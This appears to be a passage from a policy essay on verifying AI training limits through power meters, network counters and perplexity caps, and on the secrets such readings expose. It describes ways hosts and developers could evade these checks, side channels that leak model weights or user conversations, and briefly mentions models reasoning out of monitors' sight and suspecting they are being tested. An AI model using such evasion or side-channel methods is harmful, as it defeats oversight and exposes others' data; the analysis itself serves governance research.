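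One response is to lower the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. On the assumptions above, inspectors using power meters could then safely ignore only sites below about 0.6 megawatts, down from about 6. They would have to inspect many more buildings, and further progress in algorithms would make the new threshold less effective too.

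The other response is to measure a company's total computing instead of single runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Total computing may therefore be a better indicator of a company's rate of progress than the size of any one run, and a power meter measures totals much better than single runs.

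*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its chip-hours, its purpose and the model involved, then publish what share went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent when companies agree to slow down, with 51 percent going to customers. Dean and Larsen consider simple auditing of the logs too weak, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. No sensor can supply the label for a job's purpose, and a power meter could only show whether the total logged chip-hours were plausible.

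### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the model instead of the machines. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A tester can then give it text it has never seen and calculate the average

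L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the actual second token, and so on. L is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better prediction. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as this formula does, the correct token typically got a probability of about 40 percent from its 2024 model GPT-4o, which had a loss of 0.904, and about 47 percent from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761.

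Pachocki published such figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that there was little test text and that one critic suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

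Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range in about two and a half months. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

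Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and considers it a much better guide to a model's abilities than the number of training operations. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the first of which is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. 机器之心 gives the figures. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

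| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect, but companies would put more effort into the uncapped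 stages, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. A developer under a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is, and could easily make it so by, for instance, changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training goal. Customers never see the loss, so a bad figure does the company no harm. To make a model look worse on a capability index, by contrast, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors who read the training code and data would catch crude tricks, but admit that it may be unclear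 what counts as a trick.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, but testers can fix this. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 300 for both. If one splits the passage into 400 tokens and the other into 500, their losses are 0.75 and 0.60. Claude Fable 5.2's published loss of 0.237 therefore cannot be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, and the two companies also did not publish results on a shared test. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common set of test texts.

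The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because flaws in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes, because it covers four models from one company and the model with the best score was also the most inclined to suspect it was being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges the opposite risk, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it.

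Larsen and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete but still favor it, because a standard that covers only pretraining could later expand to other stages. They worry more about methods that companies would discover but not use while the limit held. If the limit ended or someone broke it, those methods could quickly restore much of the delayed progress. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures, including capability scores after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

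Perplexity is a single number, as a good narrow meter's output should be, but the inspecting party cannot read it from a cable or a supply line. Someone has to run the model on secret test text, and the inspecting party has to know that the model tested is the one in the host's racks, not a weaker substitute. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests inside protected areas of the chip, where neither side can see the other's data, and checking afterward that the same weights are in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

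## What AI data center readings would give away, and how to limit them

A power meter or byte counter could help check a limit on AI training, but its readings can also reveal information that the host would rather keep private. How much they reveal depends mainly on how often the instrument takes readings and how close it is to the chips.

### What an AI host protects

A model's weights are usually the host's most valuable secret. Someone who steals them needs only enough suitable chips to run the model, whereas someone who steals centrifuge drawings still has years of engineering ahead. The architecture (the number, size and type of a model's layers) and the training methods contain much less information than the weights. An engineer could write many of these details on one page, and they would help a rival build a similar model at lower cost.

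Hosts also hold their customers' prompts and documents, and may want to hide how they use their capacity. If a company moves most of its accelerators from serving customers to training, a rival who sees the change may guess that a new model is coming and roughly when.

Companies already keep such details from outsiders. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) charts the communication in training jobs at a partner company but withholds the models' names. According to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), cloud customers often hide even from their provider how many machines a training job uses and how they have divided the work. Power records from whole data centers are proprietary too, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests its method on simulated ones.

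### Telling training from inference

When accelerators in training pause together to exchange gradients, their power falls by about 30 percent. Inference lacks this cycle, which takes between two thirds of a second and two seconds in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues.

The software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that drifts only slowly. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use the same kind of search. The software found at least 96 percent of the simulated training runs and gave false alarms on 1 percent of the records that contained no large run.

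The simulation may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had to build the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. The 6.2-second training steps of Llama 3.1 405B were also longer than any cycle the software looks for. Kimpson and colleagues say the search could extend to longer cycles, but it would need longer stretches of data.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Accuracy changed little when they kept only one reading in 256.

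*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one set of readings a second was enough to separate training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. But each set contained nine quantities, including memory use and temperature as well as power, read from counters inside the chip. A host controls the software that reports those counters, so an inspecting party could trust the readings only if the chip itself prevented tampering.

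### Recognizing the model

Readings from a single chip can also show which model is running. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes on an Nvidia A40. Their software identified the model's family with over 89 percent average accuracy and got details such as the number of layers right every time. However, it chose from a few known models. An unfamiliar model spread over hundreds of accelerators, with thousands of customers using it at once, would be much harder to recognize.

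Electromagnetic emissions carry more detail than power readings. Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy at the NDSS security conference in 2026. From up to 6 meters away, it identified a model's layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0 percent accuracy. They tested it on consumer graphics cards, not in a hall where thousands of accelerators emit at once. *Kraken* (2026) describes recovering some of a model's weights from emissions close to the chip and reports detectable leakage a meter away, through glass. A sensor without direct access to the data can therefore still pick up some of the weights, the host's most valuable secret, if it is fast enough and close enough.

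### What traffic gives away

In training, even a count of bytes contains information about the model. For the simplest layout, in which every accelerator holds a full copy of the model, Li and colleagues give the traffic in each step as

V = N × b × 2(d − 1) / d

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes for each, and d is the number of copies. With 128 copies and 2 bytes per weight, a count of 1.61 terabytes per step would mean a model of about 405 billion weights. Layouts that split the model between accelerators need a longer calculation, but Li and colleagues could still compute the traffic in advance for models of 39 to 145 billion weights.

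Combining two readings that look harmless can also reveal a secret that neither meter measures, such as the number of tokens in each training step, which developers choose with care. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the number of operations in a step gives the number of tokens once the model's size is known. Suppose a power reading indicates 16,384 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and each step lasts 6.2 seconds. If the traffic shows 405 billion weights, each step must process about 17 million tokens.

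Records of individual transfers give away much more than totals. Jiang and colleagues used logs from the network switches of a working cloud platform. The logs showed the time, sender, receiver, size and duration of each transfer, but not its contents. One minute of logs was enough to identify, with 100 percent accuracy, the training jobs and how each had divided its model. Customers had been keeping these details from the provider.

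Customers' conversations can leak in the same way. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted packets in replies from 28 models. They asked about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about this topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the models. Padding the packets, grouping them or adding fake ones reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. A meter that reported only the site's total bytes each hour would not expose individual conversations, because it would not keep the packet sizes.

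### Slower readings and totals

The simplest way to protect the host is to take fewer readings. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected almost every training run. With one reading a second it detected 33 percent, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Averaging has the same effect, because a cycle that lasts one second disappears from a one-second average.

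That would not hide every run's cycle, though. A one-second average would leave a 6.2-second cycle almost unchanged, so a host wanting to hide the length of its steps would need averages over several minutes. Even hourly figures would show some difference between training and inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training at that resolution to a large, steady industrial load, while inference varies with demand. But an inspecting party with only hourly figures could easily confuse a training run with any other job that keeps the chips busy around the clock.

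| Power reading | What it can show |
|---|---|
| About 39,000 a second, one chip | Training, inference or other work, within five seconds |
| 7 a second, one chip | Which of several known models is running |
| 2 a second, whole site | The rhythm of a large training run, within five minutes |
| Hourly, whole site | Whether the load is steady or follows demand |
| Yearly total, whole site | An upper limit on the computing done |

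The yearly total reveals the least of these readings, but it is weak evidence of what a large site did with its energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in which the energy for one operation varied by a factor of two within the same number format. In the worst case, an energy total could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. This theoretical limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. In actual runs, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chips' capacity.

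They could bring the limit down to 0.059 only if the inspecting party had much more than a meter. It would have to re-run the declared work on its own hardware and know the chips' clock speed, which nobody can yet verify from outside. It would also have to assume that any hidden work resembled two workloads the researchers had measured. Even then, if the same fraction held for a 1-gigawatt site with GB200-generation chips, the site would have room for about nine runs of 10^26 operations a year. An energy total protects the host's secrets well, but the host would have to disclose many of them to make it strong evidence.

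### One meter for the whole site

Measuring the site as a whole hides what any one chip or customer is doing, but it does much less to hide a large training run. If the power draw of 10,000 servers varies independently, the variations mostly cancel, and the total varies proportionally only a hundredth as much as a single server's. When accelerators train together, their power draw rises and falls together, so the variations add up. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements that fit this, in which training left only about 3 percent of the rated power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

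A site meter could miss a run that uses a small part of a big site. Kimpson and colleagues' software detected every simulated run that drew a fifth of the power, the smallest share they tried. But a run of 10^26 operations spread over a year needs only roughly 1 percent of a 1-gigawatt site's power. Separate meters on each row of racks would be more likely to detect it, but they would also show how the host divides its building between jobs. In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues consider using one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

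Power smoothing could also lead to meters being placed further inside the data center. Rapid swings in power use during training cause problems for electricity grids, so a host may have a legitimate reason to install batteries that even them out. A meter on the supply line would then record a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the accelerators, but that meter would be closer to what the host wants to protect.

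### Bands, yes-or-no answers and delays

A meter could report a range instead of a number. For a site with a 5-megawatt limit, reporting only "above" or "below" is enough and would hide the host's daily pattern of use. At a 1-gigawatt site, bands 100 megawatts wide would conceal most changes in customer demand, but they would also let a host use an extra 100 megawatts all year without leaving its band. That adds up to 876 gigawatt-hours, enough for nine runs of 10^26 operations on H100-generation chips or nearly 16 on the next generation.

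A sealed device could also look for the rhythm of training and report only yes or no. If it had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each five-minute window, it would raise about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the windows into one test, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Within a day, the test also caught 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

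A "yes" could still come from permitted work. Bulk jobs, such as running a model over a huge set of documents, can have a rhythm like that of training. A site allowed to do small training runs would also trigger the alarm, because the rhythm does not indicate a run's size. The host would then have to disclose more to clear itself, which is the kind of trouble Urenco's staff feared from false alarms in the yes-or-no enrichment monitor.

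Delaying the data protects a host's plans more than its technology. If a host released its readings three months after the end of each quarter, rivals would learn little from them about its next model. The inspecting party would eventually see everything, but perhaps too late. A 100-day run that began on the first day of a quarter would have been over for nearly three months when the first readings arrived. An agreement could combine the two methods by requiring an immediate yes or no and the detailed record later. Iran's sealed recordings show the risk of leaving that record with the host in the meantime.

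### Sensors that cannot read the secret

The best protection is an instrument that physically cannot detect what the host wants to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can indicate the type of work but cannot measure total energy. A power meter behind an electrical filter that blocked everything faster than one cycle a minute could measure total energy but would miss the rhythm of nearly any training run, and no software change could recover the lost detail. The host could test such a filter in its own laboratory before allowing it into the building.

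The host would also want to know that the box contains nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, that hosts scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and that the devices have no internet connection. The host could also cap how much data leaves. A meter that sends one 2-byte reading an hour sends about 17.5 kilobytes a year, so a 2-terabyte model would take more than 100 million years to leak through it. The cap is much less useful for small secrets, because a hidden program could send out a few hundred bytes describing the model's architecture within weeks.

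A network tap, which copies the data passing between accelerators, cannot have this kind of physical protection. A gamma-ray detector on a pipe never receives the design of the centrifuges, so even a badly programmed one could not reveal it. The tap does receive secret data, including changes to the model's weights during training, so the host has to rely on the tap's software to discard the data or on encryption to keep it from the inspecting party.

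According to Baker and colleagues, a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the device has the key, and either makes the data easier for a thief to read. They propose analyzing the copied data on a small computer cluster that both sides trust. The inspecting party would supply and secure the chips, while the host would control everything that leaves the room. This might work, but a mistake would do far more harm than with a pipe monitor, because a host cannot take back leaked weights.

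### Which Russian terms could carry over

Russia accepted the BDMS after a trial at an American plant, under Russian certification rules, and as part of a deal that brought it money and access to a market. Some of these conditions would suit AI better than others.

A trial at the inspecting party's own site looks the easiest to copy. A government could put the meter on one of its own supercomputers, or on a willing company's data center, and let the other side's engineers watch. The research also needs such a trial. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real training with an outside meter, but they did not have the equipment in October 2026.

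Host certification would be just as important, given the fear of hidden functions, but the Russian pace would be a problem. The first BDMS arrived more than two years after the ministry agreed to it, and a data center may replace its chips within a few years. A meter on the supply line could stay in place, since it measures electricity whatever the chips are, but the software that interprets its readings might need retraining each time the chips change. Software that Rahman and Tajdari trained on one type of data center chip was right more than 90 percent of the time when tested on another. When they trained it on consumer chips, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50 percent.

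Russia supplied the BDMS's radioactive sources, and the host of an AI data center could likewise supply the sensors that measure electric current. Sensors that read a few percent low could hide several large training runs a year at a 1-gigawatt site, so the inspecting party would need its own way to check them, as the Americans had for the sources. Electricity bills might serve as that check where the host does not own the power plant.

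Reciprocity did little to persuade Russia, which hardly used its rights in America. It could matter much more between the United States and China, because both have leading AI companies and would want to see the other's readings. If each side had to install the same device, neither could add a hidden function without risking its own secrets. A company under a domestic regulator would get no readings in return, although it might accept a meter more readily if its competitors had to install one too.

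The $100 million that USEC advanced to Russia would be small next to the cost of an AI data center's chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, a 1-gigawatt site could power about 714,000 of the H100 generation. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues cite, they would cost $21 billion, about 200 times the advance. Market access is a better parallel. Russia could sell its uranium in America because Washington believed that it came from weapons. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers use exported AI chips, targeted rules might replace bans on whole countries. Buyers that wanted the chips would then have a reason to accept the meter.

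Governments should agree on the terms for releasing data before monitors are installed. The first BDMS ran for months before the two governments had agreed on how to use its results. For AI data centers, governments would have to settle who sees the readings, at what level of detail, and what happens when a reading doesn't match the host's records.

All of this is harder at an AI data center because more parties are involved. The Russian ministry that signed for the monitors also ran the plants, but an AI data center may have one company that owns the building and chips, another that trains models there, and thousands of customers, each with secrets to keep from the others. A government that signed an agreement would need the legal power to bind all of them.

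There are also many more places to cover. Covering three Russian blending plants took eight years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring wherever anyone gathers more than the equivalent of 16 H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. No government could negotiate a separate annex for each site, so the terms would have to be standard from the start.

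### Where the proposals stand

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have accepted a meter of this kind, though the evidence is indirect and a company could be running an unannounced trial. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the reports relied on the developers' own statements. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

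The most ambitious advocates would start with open inspection rather than narrow meters. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and technical devices would later take over some of the work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider their plan better than a race to superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart also recommend physical inspections in place of technical devices while the technology is immature. An AI host would then face open inspection before the narrow meter, whereas the nuclear instruments were attractive because they measured only agreed quantities.

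Much of the published doubt about verification comes from people who want it to work. Kimpson and colleagues studied energy totals and conclude that power measurements alone constrain computing only weakly. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of those who run it.

When Chaudhuri and colleagues told Nvidia that its power and temperature readings could be used to identify models, the company replied that customers with more sensitive work should have these readings turned off. But Rahman and Tajdari's method of detecting training depends on the same kind of readings.
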